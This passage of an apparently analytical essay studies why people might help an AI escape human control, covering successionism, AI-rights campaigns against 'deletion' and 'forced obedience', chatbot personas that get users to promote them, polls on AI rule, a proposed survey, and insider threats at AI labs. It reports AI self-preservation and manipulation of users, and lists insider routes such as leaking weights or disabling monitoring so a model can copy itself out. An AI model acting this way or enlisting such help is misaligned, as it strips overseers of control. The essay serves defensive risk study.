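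Kulveit also questions the legitimacy of succession, arguing that most people want their children to inherit the world, so succession would in practice require force or trickery. This is a strong objection to anyone who would help an AI take over in secret. It is weaker against Sutton, who says he wants consent but doesn't explain how billions of people would give it.

Kulveit's argument for waiting is harder for a successionist to reject. People don't understand consciousness or value well, so by replacing humanity they might irreversibly destroy the things that make a future worth having. Anyone who wants the universe to go well should share that worry, even if they don't care which species is in charge. An AI's eloquence wouldn't settle the matter, since, as Kulveit points out, chatbots already persuade some users to give them resources and campaign for their rights without having made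 much progress in moral philosophy.

Landymore thinks successionists contradict themselves by calling humanity expendable while giving conscious beings a grand role in the cosmos. This reply is weaker, because a person can consistently value conscious minds without caring whether they are human.

Another critic, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, considers the appeal of successionism a symptom of social breakdown. In an interview for Vox, reposted as *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she says that people are lonelier, more tired and less certain about the future, and so find it hard to have faith in one another. If she is right, successionism may share some causes with the Need for Chaos, which tends to be higher among lonely people.

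Kulveit suggests that people who build AI while knowing the arguments that it could be catastrophic feel a painful tension, and that successionism relieves it by making them heroes of cosmic progress. He expects the tension to be strongest among those closest to the work. One commenter objected that someone could write a similar essay about belief in AI risk, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them. The objection seems fair, and Kulveit offers no data. But if his guess is right, successionists at an AI company will tend to be proud of their work rather than bitter about it.

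### How many AI researchers hold the view?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people in AI development hold this view. An estimate of 5 to 10 percent circulates online without a source. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who knows many people in the industry, told the Wall Street Journal that believers are few but hold very influential positions. He may be right, but this is only his impression, and he is an outspoken critic of Silicon Valley.

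Estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe don't show how many people want one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A researcher who answered 50% might be working to prevent that outcome. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% before it began, but this is not evidence that half of them wanted it to happen.

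Public statements by company leaders are also weak evidence of what their staff believe. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in May 2026 that the company wants to build tools that help people, "not entities to replace them" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). He has obvious reasons to say so whatever his staff believe. A useful survey of researchers would have to be anonymous and cover whether they would accept replacement by AI, under what conditions, and whether they would act to bring it about.

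### Freedom for AI, and love for a chatbot

Demands for chatbot autonomy have begun to appear, as Hendrycks and colleagues predicted. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded the United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) after conversations with a chatbot called Maya (Crouse, 2025, *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks*). Maya told the Guardian that UFAIR doesn't claim that every AI is conscious, but wants to protect AI systems from "deletion, denial and forced obedience" in case one of them is (Briefly, *Can AIs suffer?*). In October 2025, UFAIR's *Public Rights Notice on the Ethical Deletion of AI Advocates* called on companies and governments to stop deleting AI systems that had taken part in advocacy or public research.

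UFAIR asks for this openly and doesn't call for society to fall. But what it calls forced obedience comes close to what safety researchers call corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, an online essay about chatbot personas, opposes research on corrigibility and alignment because he expects OpenAI to use it to make AI "more slavelike". He would like researchers to work on making AI good instead. He therefore rejects a central safeguard out of concern for AI systems, while still hoping that they will treat people well.

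Many users defend one particular chatbot rather than AI in general. Around April 2025, people began reporting that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, had "awakened", and they shared prompts that could produce similar personas in other conversations (CivAI's *Parasitic AI*). Adele Lopez (2025) argues in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that these personas get their users to promote the personas' interests, which include creating more personas. She thinks most cases are parasitic, though many seem harmless and few involve psychosis. A commenter on the piece suggested, more charitably, that the users believe they are giving humanitarian aid to beings in danger.

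People who want to protect an AI out of kindness can still be dangerous. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post, mentions death threats to OpenAI employees from users attached to GPT-4o. One forum post is weak evidence for such a serious accusation, but someone who thinks a company is about to kill a friend could plausibly become desperate. That person might try to steal or preserve one model and have no interest in freeing any other.

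### Distrust of rulers, and hatred of AI

Some people want AI to govern because they think human rulers are corrupt or incompetent. They don't necessarily dislike existing institutions, and may expect courts, hospitals and tax offices to work better under a ruler that can't take bribes. Since they want reliable government, they have good reason to want the AI tested. They would object mainly to controls that let politicians or companies overrule it. If voters handed power to an AI and could still take it back, that wouldn't be an AI takeover, but it could become one if the AI later refused to give up power.

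People hostile to AI expect it to make the powerful more powerful. In Qureshi's (2026) podcast, the writer Jasmine Sun discusses "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power at everyone else's expense. In the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres, though a few people have turned to violence. Someone who hates the political and economic system may well hate AI companies most of all, and would then want to stop AI rather than release it from human control.

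This is why general anger is a poor guide to the danger. A successionist at an AI laboratory may value order, get on well with her managers and have access to the most capable models. She would probably score low on the Need for Chaos scale. Her angriest colleague might score high and want the company shut down. Screening for hatred of the system would flag the colleague and miss the successionist.

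The colleague could still cause a loss of control by accident, for example by publishing a model's weights to humiliate the company. The two questions can help establish what a person is likely to attempt, but not everything that might result.

### Where the positions overlap

People don't always fit into one row of the table. Sutton is a successionist, but when he says that nation states are "out of control", he sounds like someone who distrusts human rulers. Way of the Future, an attempt in 2015 to found a religion around an AI "Godhead", could appeal both to people who want a wiser ruler and to people who want a successor. Kulveit adds that chatbot personas spread mild successionist ideas through talk of partnership and cosmic evolution. Someone who starts by defending a favourite chatbot might gradually adopt these ideas.

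Successionists and people who want destruction can also share a contempt for humanity. Kulveit quotes Faggella calling "dumb apes forever" a terrible ending for life on Earth. Most people who talk like this are arguing about the distant future, but the same contempt could appeal to someone who wants humans gone and doesn't much care what comes next. An assessor should ask whether the person would still want humanity replaced if the successor turned out to be stupid or cruel, because a successionist has good reason to say no.

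Violent extremists may be the hardest to classify. Peden describes many of them as having unclear and unstable beliefs drawn from several ideologies, and he finds that nihilists and accelerationists meet in the same online circles. A person might promise an ethnostate in one post and the end of all human life in the next. Such a person may not know his own answer to the question about the existing order, so an assessor would do better to look at what he is preparing to do.

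### An ambiguous remark

Suppose the engineer from the first section writes to a colleague the morning after an election, "Humans have had their turn. Let the AI take over." She is most likely joking or fed up. If her employer has some other reason to take the remark seriously, it should ask what she wants to happen to the existing order. If she says that politicians are hopeless but ordinary life should carry on, that counts against a destructive motive. If she says that humanity should make way for something better, that points to successionism. If she says that she wants everything to burn, the research on Need for Chaos becomes relevant.

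Suppose she gives the answer about politicians, and when asked what she expects the AI to do, says that it would at least be fair. That sounds like a preference for AI rule. Her employer can test this by asking what should happen if the model was found lying to its testers. If she says the company should shut it down and fix it, she supports the safeguard that matters most here, whatever she thinks of the election. If she says nobody has the right to alter it, her sympathy is with the AI, and her employer should think carefully before letting her switch off the AI's monitoring on her own.

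## Testing whether the wish to destroy predicts support for AI takeover

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that asks the same people whether they want society torn down and whether they would welcome an AI takeover. Nobody seems to have tested whether the wish for destruction is linked to a willingness to sabotage safeguards either. How often that wish leads to sympathy for uncontrolled AI is therefore still a guess, and the 10% used in the first section's arithmetic was invented.

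Someone who wants to destroy institutions might welcome AI as a way to do it, or might hate AI as the latest product of those same institutions. Researchers have studied related questions, such as whether suspicious people like AI and whether voters would let an AI govern. Most of this work measures what people expect from AI, which is a poor proxy for what they want from it.

### Callous people and suspicious people

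The closest study of personality is *Attitudes Towards AI*, by Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024). They surveyed 298 Americans who do small paid tasks online, and measured their general attitude to AI with twelve statements, including "AI will make this world a better place" and "I am afraid of AI". They also measured conspiracy mentality (the tendency to suspect that secret activities lie behind public events) and the Dark Triad of personality traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

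Stein and colleagues found that people with a stronger conspiracy mentality liked AI less. Other things being equal, someone one standard deviation higher on conspiracy mentality was about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable to AI (standardised coefficient −0.22). The Dark Triad did not improve the prediction after controlling for age, gender and five broad personality traits. Taken alone, psychopathy had a slight negative correlation with liking AI (−0.12). Warm and cooperative people liked it more. Together, all the measured variables explained 14% of the variation in attitudes, so a person's character only weakly predicted their view of AI.

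If people with destructive motives resemble suspicious or callous people, these results are slight evidence against the idea that they would side with AI. But people can be suspicious or callous without wanting to destroy the existing order. Someone may suspect a cover-up because they want honest government, and a manipulative person may have benefited greatly from the way things are.

The attitude scale has a more awkward problem, because it may not distinguish people who hope AI will wreck society from people who have no strong feelings about AI. People in the first group should reject the statement that AI will make the world better, but might agree with another of the twelve statements, "I look forward to future AI developments". Averaging their answers would put them near the middle of the scale, where the second group would also be.

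Studies of perceived risk have the same difficulty. In one sample of 325 people, Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted how people perceived the risks of present-day AI. Among those who said they knew something about machine learning, the Dark Triad was also associated with judgements about whether a highly intelligent AI would deceive people. *Investigating the dark side of artificial intelligence* (Montag and Elhai, 2025) examined how far people agree with statements about AI's negative consequences, and also concerns the Dark Triad and conspiracy mentality. None of these questions can separate people who dread the harm from people who would enjoy it, so the answers aren't evidence for or against a link between the wish to destroy and support for AI takeover.

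*Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) dealt more directly with uncontrolled AI. It surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. One statement in the survey expressed concern that AI would "become uncontrollable". Political orientation did not correlate significantly with fear of the singularity, feelings about it or beliefs about its consequences. This is mild evidence against treating left-wing or right-wing views as a warning sign, though a sample of this size could easily miss a weak correlation.

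People with programming skills expected slightly fewer bad consequences from the singularity than people without those skills. If that holds more widely, technical workers may worry less about losing control of AI for reasons unrelated to a wish to destroy.

### Welcoming the end of the world

Some people think the end of the world would be good. Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 American adults, religious and nonreligious, for *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*. They asked how soon the end would come, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much personal control people had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. One kind was technological risk, which included unregulated AI.

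*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that participants who took a positive view of the end of the world were more willing to tolerate harm from the risk they had read about. This fits the idea that people who welcome destruction would put up with a dangerous AI. However, they were also more supportive of extreme action against the risk, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget on it. This second finding counts against the idea, because someone who wanted to sabotage safeguards should want less prevention.

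Billet and colleagues found the combination puzzling. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that some participants tend to agree with survey questions whatever their content. They would say that the end will be good, that they can tolerate the harm, and that the government should declare martial law to prevent it.

People can also view the end of the world positively for reasons other than hatred of society. This view was more common among Evangelical Protestants and Muslims, who tended to see the end as a necessary step towards something better and to expect a divine power to bring it about. People who expected divine causes gave less support to extreme preventive action, as UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* also notes. That could make them reluctant to pay for safeguards, but it gives them no obvious reason to break them, since they believe the timing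 of the end is not up to them.

Most people want humanity to survive. In a survey of 183 Americans reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% said human extinction would be bad. Asked how strongly they felt that it needed to be prevented, participants gave an average answer of 6.0 out of 7. The other 22% did not necessarily want extinction, because the only other option was "not bad", which someone indifferent could also choose.

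The better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be, with a correlation of 0.51. This is the best evidence that despair about society could weaken someone's objection to an AI that threatens everyone. But a person who objects less to a disaster may still do nothing to bring it about.

An experiment by Schubert and colleagues suggests that expectations about the future affect these judgements. They asked people to rank a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Among 99 Oxford students, 34% departed from the expected ranking, with no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Only 15% of another 97 students did so after reading that humanity would have a long and extremely happy future if it survived. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because careless students should have been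 about equally common in both groups. In the larger British and American samples, though, describing a happy future reduced unexpected rankings by only a few percentage points.

This matters for Rebuilders, who want institutions torn down so that something better can replace them. An AI that might kill everyone could prevent that better future, which gives Rebuilders a reason not to support it. People who want destruction for its own sake don't have that reason.

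Researchers should also not assume that people who put schools or hospitals ahead of preventing human extinction are indifferent to humanity's survival. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, who thought society should spend much more on preventing extinction. The American participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but people thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority.

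ORI's *The End of the World* describes a project that may provide better data. The US National Science Foundation is funding it from 2025 to 2028, and it will use nationally representative surveys to study views of extinction and of catastrophes that could cause it, including AI. The project starts from the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it. If the researchers added the seven Need for Chaos statements to one of those surveys, they could test part of the link at little extra cost.

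### Would voters let an AI govern?

Polls show much more support for AI rule than anything above would suggest. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) found that 41% of American likely voters aged 18 to 39 would support a proposal to take power from most lawmakers and let an advanced AI control most public policy decisions. In the same poll, 36% would let an AI determine people's rights, and 35% would give one control of the world's largest militaries. Rasmussen interviewed 1,496 people between 31 October and 2 November 2025.

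The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll. Donald Kendal, whom the Washington Times (2025) describes as director of Heartland's Socialism Research Center, called the results the early emergence of an "AI strong man mentality" and blamed young people's disillusionment with institutions. The newspaper quotes him as saying that young voters think the current system is failing them. The poll may still be honest, but Heartland campaigns on young people's political views and so has an interest in an alarming result, which is a good reason to look at the questions.

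The wording in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025) pushes people towards saying yes. Before asking about policy, the interviewer told them that many Americans were unhappy with how effective their officials and politicians were. The question on rights began by mentioning dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court, and the one on armies began by mentioning the war in Ukraine. In all three questions, the interviewer also asked people to imagine that AI "continues to improve".

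In the military question, the AI's purpose was to reduce deaths from war, so someone who said yes may have wanted to save lives rather than to destroy. None of the questions specified whether people could take the power back. A respondent who imagined an AI civil service that parliament could switch off would therefore count as a supporter alongside one who wanted permanent rule by AI.

Kendal's explanation also goes beyond the data. The five questions that Rasmussen Reports published with these results covered Donald Trump's performance, the 2024 vote and the three proposals. None measured disillusionment, let alone a wish to destroy institutions. The breakdown by approval of Trump is the closest available substitute.

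| View of Trump's performance | People | Support AI control of policy | Say they voted for Harris in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly approve | 368 | 57% | 24% |
| Somewhat approve | 338 | 48% | 15% |
| Somewhat disapprove | 176 | 51% | 36% |
| Strongly disapprove | 568 | 24% | 82% |

Support was highest among the people happiest with the president, and people who hadn't voted in 2024 were less supportive than average (35%). Both findings seem to count against disillusionment as the cause. But Arceneaux's preliminary results suggest that people with a high Need for Chaos leaned towards Trump in 2024, so some of his keenest supporters may approve of him because they want institutions torn down. We can't tell from the table which reading is right.

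The last column may partly reflect people who just picked the first answer to every question. In the figures from Rasmussen Reports, nearly a quarter of people who strongly approved of Trump said they had voted for his opponent, Kamala Harris, a higher share than among those who only somewhat approved. Some may have changed their minds, but "strongly approve", "Harris" and "strongly support" were each the first answer listed for their question.

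About 88 people said they strongly approved of Trump but had voted for Harris, which is an unlikely combination. In an extreme case, all of them answered carelessly and all supported AI control of policy. Removing them would then lower overall support only from 41% to 37%, but would lower support among Trump's strongest supporters from 57% to about 43%. This many careless answers could therefore produce much of the apparent difference between political groups.

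Polls from 2026 show that the public is wary of AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. According to Gallup (2026), only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and trust has fallen especially sharply since 2025 among adults under 30. In the British part of a nine-country survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), agreement averaged 5.4 out of 7 for four statements about AI's risks and 4.4 for four statements about its benefits. One of the risks was losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions.

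These polls asked different questions, so they don't refute the 41%. A young voter might distrust AI companies and still think an AI would govern better than Congress. But when researchers have asked about particular decisions, people have wanted to keep humans in charge. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after the boom. Far fewer people in the later survey wanted AI to make decisions, such as medical diagnoses and whether to release prisoners, with humans only able to step in. Hiring was the only exception, and support there rose only from 18% to 20%.

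The sponsors' own earlier poll also casts doubt on the idea of an enthusiastic public. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), from a Heartland survey that spring of 1,067 likely voters, 72% said they were concerned about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which is on the other side and campaigns for tighter control of AI, also gets results that suit it. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of adults think advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Mentioning missing safeguards in the question encourages worry, much as Heartland's complaints about politicians encourage support for replacing them.

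### How forty careless people can create a link

Careless answers distort a survey's results more when the opinion in question is rare. Support for an AI takeover against people's will is probably much rarer than support for Heartland's proposals, so the results of a survey about it could be badly misleading even if almost everyone answered seriously.

A hypothetical survey of 2,000 people includes the Need for Chaos scale and a question about backing an AI takeover. Among the 1,920 who answer carefully, 5% score high on the scale and 1% back a takeover, and the two are unrelated. Another 40 people agree with every statement without reading it, and the last 40 reject every statement.

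| Respondents | High on chaos | High scorers who back takeover | Everyone else | Others who back takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 careful | 96 | 1 | 1,824 | 18 |
| 40 who agree with everything | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 who reject everything | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| All 2,000 | 136 | 41 | 1,864 | 18 |

Among the people who read the questions, there is no link between Need for Chaos and support for an AI takeover, but the survey would still find one. It would find that 30% of high scorers back a takeover (41 of 136), compared with 1% of everyone else (18 of 1,864). A newspaper could truthfully report that high scorers were thirty times as likely to back one. The correlation would be 0.43, larger than the 0.35 that Bertrams and Krispenz found between Need for Chaos and willingness to support or join violent action.

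Nearly all of the distortion comes from the 40 people who agree with everything. They are only 2% of the sample, but they outnumber the careful supporters of a takeover two to one, and all of them are among the high scorers. The 40 people who reject everything have little effect because they are a small part of a group of more than 1,800.

If careful people supported the proposal as often as Heartland's respondents did (41%), the same 40 people would raise support among high scorers only to 58%, compared with 40% among the rest. That difference would still be misleading, but it would be far smaller than thirtyfold.

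Two per cent is a plausible assumption. Stein and colleagues recruited 353 people for their personality study and excluded 55 of them, or 16%. Ten gave an age that didn't match their year of birth, six failed to name an aubergine in a photograph, nine could not say what the study was about, and 30 finished in under three minutes. The original plan was to exclude everyone who took less than four minutes, which would have removed another 51 people. They repeated the analysis with that limit and found no noteworthy differences. If one in eight of the 55 excluded people had agreed with everything, they would have made up about 2% of the original sample.

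Attention checks only partly correct for people who agree with everything. Even if the checks caught nine out of ten of them, four would remain, and support among high scorers would still appear to be 5%, five times the true figure. A survey therefore needs statements worded in both directions. If someone agrees both that an AI should rule and that people must always be able to switch it off, her contradictory answers cancel out.

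Reverse-worded statements also cause problems, as Bertrams and Krispenz found with the two pro-order statements on the longer chaos scale. Stein and colleagues used six favourable and six unfavourable statements about AI, and in an earlier sample of 490 people the wording accounted for about 21% of the variation the statements shared. A good reversed statement for Need for Chaos should be about destruction rather than order, such as "I would be sad to see my country's institutions collapse".

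### A study that could answer the question

A useful study would have to measure support for takeover and support for sabotage separately. For takeover, researchers could ask whether it would be good if an AI system seized control of governments and nobody could ever remove it. They should also ask about an AI that voters could dismiss, so that people who just want better government can choose that option instead. Follow-up questions about what people expect the AI to do would identify successionists and others who might back a takeover without wanting destruction.

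Questions about sabotage also need a comparison. Participants could judge one employee who secretly switches off a powerful model's monitoring so that the model can copy itself to outside computers, and another who secretly deletes the same model so that nobody can use it. Someone who approves of both probably likes sabotage or dislikes AI companies, and has no particular sympathy for uncontrolled AI. Someone who prefers freeing the model to deleting it would be showing evidence of that sympathy.

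Researchers should report results separately for Rebuilders and for people who want destruction for its own sake, since an average chaos score mixes the two. They should also measure distrust of institutions and general attitudes to AI. If Need for Chaos predicts support for takeover only because distrustful people score high on both, employers or governments that watch for chaos-seekers would be looking for the wrong trait. But distrust may also be part of what makes people want chaos, and controlling for it would then hide some of a real effect. Researchers should therefore publish the result with and without these controls.

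The study could also adapt the experiments by Fitz and colleagues, in which people at the very top of the chaos scale became less willing to gamble when they read about losses. Participants would imagine that a failure threatens 600 hospitals. Human managers can keep 200 open for certain. An AI that nobody could later overrule has a one-in-three chance of keeping all 600 open and a two-in-three chance of keeping none open. Half the participants would read the outcomes described as hospitals kept open, and half as hospitals closed. Another group would face the same odds with an ordinary emergency plan in place of the AI, so that a general willingness to gamble isn't mistaken for support for uncontrolled AI. As in the original experiments, which used jobs instead of hospitals, people who want as much destruction as possible should gamble under both wordings.

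All of this relies on what people say, so a study could also measure behaviour. Participants could supervise a simulated AI assistant that manages a shared pot of real money, with a monitor that stops it if it breaks the group's rules. Each participant in one group could secretly pay 20 cents to switch off the monitor for the rest of the game. Paying would bring no reward, so greed couldn't explain it, although curiosity might. Participants in a second group could pay the same amount to destroy part of the pot directly. If high scorers in the second group paid to destroy money but those in the first left the monitor on, that would suggest they like destruction but don't want to leave it to a machine. The researchers would make up everyone's losses afterwards.

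The study would need a large sample. Suppose 5% of people score high, and 3% of high scorers back a takeover compared with 1% of everyone else. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 6,300 careful respondents. They could use fewer if they ran a short first survey to find high scorers and then invited more of them to the main study.

Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish what would count against the link. Any of these results would weaken it:

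- Careful high scorers are no more likely than other people to back a takeover that nobody can reverse, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a difference that matters.
- The link appears when agreeing means support for AI, but vanishes when agreeing means opposition.
- High scorers approve of deleting the model at least as much as they approve of freeing it.
- High scorers choose the AI gamble no more often than the same gamble without AI.
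- In the game, they switch off the monitor no more often than other people do.

If the behavioural result alone was negative, high scorers might still sympathise with uncontrolled AI but be unwilling to pay even 20 cents for it. The doubt would then be about a later step in the chain, from sympathy to intention.

A survey of the general public would not be enough for AI companies, because Need for Chaos might go with different views among AI researchers than among the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found such a difference for religion when it asked both groups whether anyone should build AI systems that have experiences of their own. Religious members of the public were more supportive of regulating and banning such systems, whereas religious AI researchers were more likely to say that governments should encourage them.

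Researchers therefore need to study technical workers separately. The researchers would have to be independent, because few employees would admit to sympathy for an escaped model in a survey their employer might see. The study would also need a large sample. If 500 technical workers took part and 5% scored high, it would include only 25 high scorers. Even if none of them backed a takeover, the true share among people like them could be as high as 11%. Researchers would have to combine samples from many companies to get a much more precise estimate.

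## Judging the risk from AI company staff

Until researchers survey AI company employees in that way, the best evidence about them is what insiders have done at AI companies and in fields with a longer record of betrayal, such as nuclear security.

An insider is more dangerous than an outsider with the same motive because the insider already has access that the outsider would have to steal. An employee may work every day with a model that nobody outside the company has seen, while an outsider must rely on open-weight models, which are less capable than the best closed ones. The employee also knows which alarms her colleagues take seriously, and they will probably assume anything odd she does is an honest mistake.

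Someone in her position could help an AI escape human control in four broad ways:

- **Leaking weights.** Nobody can call the file back afterwards, so this is the hardest to undo.
- **Weakening safeguards.** Colleagues can restore a safeguard once they notice. The harm depends on how long that takes and what the model does in the meantime.
- **Altering training.** The effects may appear only months later, in a model that has passed its tests.
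- **Ignoring warnings.** This takes no skill and can pass for overwork.

Ignored warnings show why a company shouldn't rely on judging people's motives. Requiring two people to look at every serious warning protects the company against both a saboteur and a tired employee.

### What insiders at AI companies have done

The clearest allegation of sabotage comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024 it announced that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's model. ByteDance said that rumours of 8,000 affected chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated, and that its commercial products were unaffected. It then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Chinese media reported that he was unhappy with how his team allocated computing resources. If so, he had a workplace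 grievance. He also seems to have wanted a career in AI. In December 2024, a paper with him as first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

Employees at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have changed the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 users found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said a recent recruit had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Three months later, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had got round its review process to make an unauthorised change, but gave no name or motive.

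The May change to Grok's instructions was political, but making a chatbot repeat a political claim is very different from trying to free it from human control. An assessor should be more worried that xAI had known since February that one employee could change those instructions alone, but promised stricter review only after it happened again.

In the best-proven case, the motives were money and ambition. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software behind Google's AI computers while building his own company in China.

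The online leak of a Mistral model's weights in January 2024 had a more innocent explanation. The French company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a compressed copy of an old model, so the leak did little harm, but it shows that people outside a company's own staff can have authorised access to its weights.

Nobody has shown that any of these people wanted to destroy a political system or free an AI from human control. This is only weakly reassuring, because companies have good reasons to keep such cases quiet, and the person behind the Grok incident in May 2025 may have had a motive that nobody has guessed.

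### Money, ideology and revenge

Larger collections of insider cases exist outside AI. In 2013 Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure published its *Insider Data Collection Study*, which covered more than 100 cases at British organisations. The main motive was money in 47% of them, ideology in 20%, a desire for recognition in 14%, loyalty to friends, family or a country in 14%, and revenge in 6%.

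In the British study, ideology means any cause, so a wish to tear down the political order can explain only part of the 20%. But even a motive present in one case in five would be easy to miss at AI companies, because so few cases there are public. If insiders there had ideological motives as often as those in the British study, the chance of finding none among the four cases above with a reported motive would still be about 41% (0.8⁴).

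Revenge looks far more important in a study of sabotage alone. The US Secret Service and the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 cases of insiders who damaged their employers' computer systems between 1996 and 2002. In 84% of them, revenge was at least part of the motive. Most of the attacks followed a particular event, often a dismissal, and more than half of the attackers had already left the organisation.

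The two studies differ mainly because they looked at different acts. Most of the British cases involved leaking information or abusing a position, which can pay well, whereas wrecking a computer system rarely does. An AI company should therefore think first of money and foreign states if it is worried about stolen weights, but of people it has treated badly, or who believe it has, if it is worried about a wrecked training run. Neither study included anyone who set an AI free, so neither gives a figure for that.

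The British study also found that only 6% of the insiders had sought the job intending to abuse their access. The rest formed the intention or were recruited after they had started, by which time any check made at the interview was out of date.

### How an employee becomes a threat

The psychologists Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers describe this gradual change in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), which appeared in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Their "critical path" has four parts:

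1. **Predispositions** that a person brings to the job, such as a history of breaking rules, serious difficulty getting on with others, or ties to people who might exploit them.
2. **Stress**, which may be personal, professional or financial, such as a divorce, a lost promotion or debt.
3. **Troubling behaviour** that colleagues or managers can see, such as threats, security violations or unexplained absences.
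4. **A poor response by the organisation**, which may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly, or react so harshly that it makes a hostile act more likely.

The risk grows as these factors accumulate, though few people reach the end of the path. Suppose the engineer from the first section has a record of ignoring security rules. She loses a promotion, starts copying files she doesn't need, and tells a colleague that the company will regret how it treated her. If her manager dismisses this, she may go on to carry out an attack. He may be able to prevent that by talking to her about the promotion and limiting her access while someone investigates the copying.

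The model's weakness is that it came from case histories of people who had done serious harm. Plenty of employees get divorced, quarrel with their managers and break security rules without ever betraying anyone, and those histories can't show how many. The model is more useful as a list of things to notice than as a way to calculate a probability.

This account also gives politics a small role. A wish to see society torn down would be at most one predisposition among several, and would have little effect unless the employee came under stress and the employer responded badly. That fits Petersen and colleagues' view of the Need for Chaos as something certain people develop in bad circumstances. An employer can't do much about an employee's politics, but it can decide how to treat her when she is passed over for promotion.

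### Lessons from nuclear plants and laboratories

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, collects cases in which organisations failed to stop insiders. Bunn and Sagan found that insiders had committed or helped with every theft of weapons-usable nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In one of the best-documented thefts, in 1992, Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a Russian nuclear facility in Podolsk, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts because he needed money.

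Among their warnings, Bunn and Sagan tell organisations not to assume that insider threats happen only elsewhere, that background checks will solve the problem, or that people will read red flags correctly. They illustrate the last point with Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory. The FBI concluded that he had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had described his own paranoid thoughts in emails to a colleague, yet he kept his access to anthrax. (Ivins died before he could stand trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from.)

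The FBI suggested that Ivins wanted to rescue a struggling vaccine programme by making people take anthrax seriously. If that was right, an AI company employee might likewise cause a disaster to convince people that AI is dangerous. There is no evidence that any employee has tried this, but the possibility means that sincere concern about danger can't exempt an employee from the ordinary limits on access.

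The nuclear case closest to a destructive political motive is from South Africa. In December 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, who worked at the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town, bombed it for the African National Congress, which was fighting the apartheid government. The attack caused great damage but killed nobody, and it released no radiation because he carried it out before the reactors had started up. Wilkinson wanted to end a political order and had the access to cause a catastrophe, but he still took care not to release radiation. An engineer at an AI company who hated her government might be equally careful with an AI.

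### Aum Shinrikyo and its scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo attack, was led by Shoko Asahara, who preached that the end of the world was coming. The cult attracted educated young people. Those who worked on its weapons included Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist who led the production of nerve gas; Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology; and Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics and worked for a steel company.

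Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed some of the cult's members in prison for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a Center for a New American Security study. Most had joined for spiritual reasons. The violence came later, inside a closed group that had already killed to protect itself. Screening their politics when they joined might therefore have revealed nothing alarming. Growing loyalty to a leader who claimed the right to decide who should live would have been a better warning sign.

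Secrecy also made the cult worse at science, because it relied on trusted members even when they weren't the right experts. Its biological attacks failed, but its nerve gas killed people in two cities. A small group trying to free or misuse an AI would face the same choice between people it trusts and people with the right skills, though a capable AI model might now supply some of those skills.

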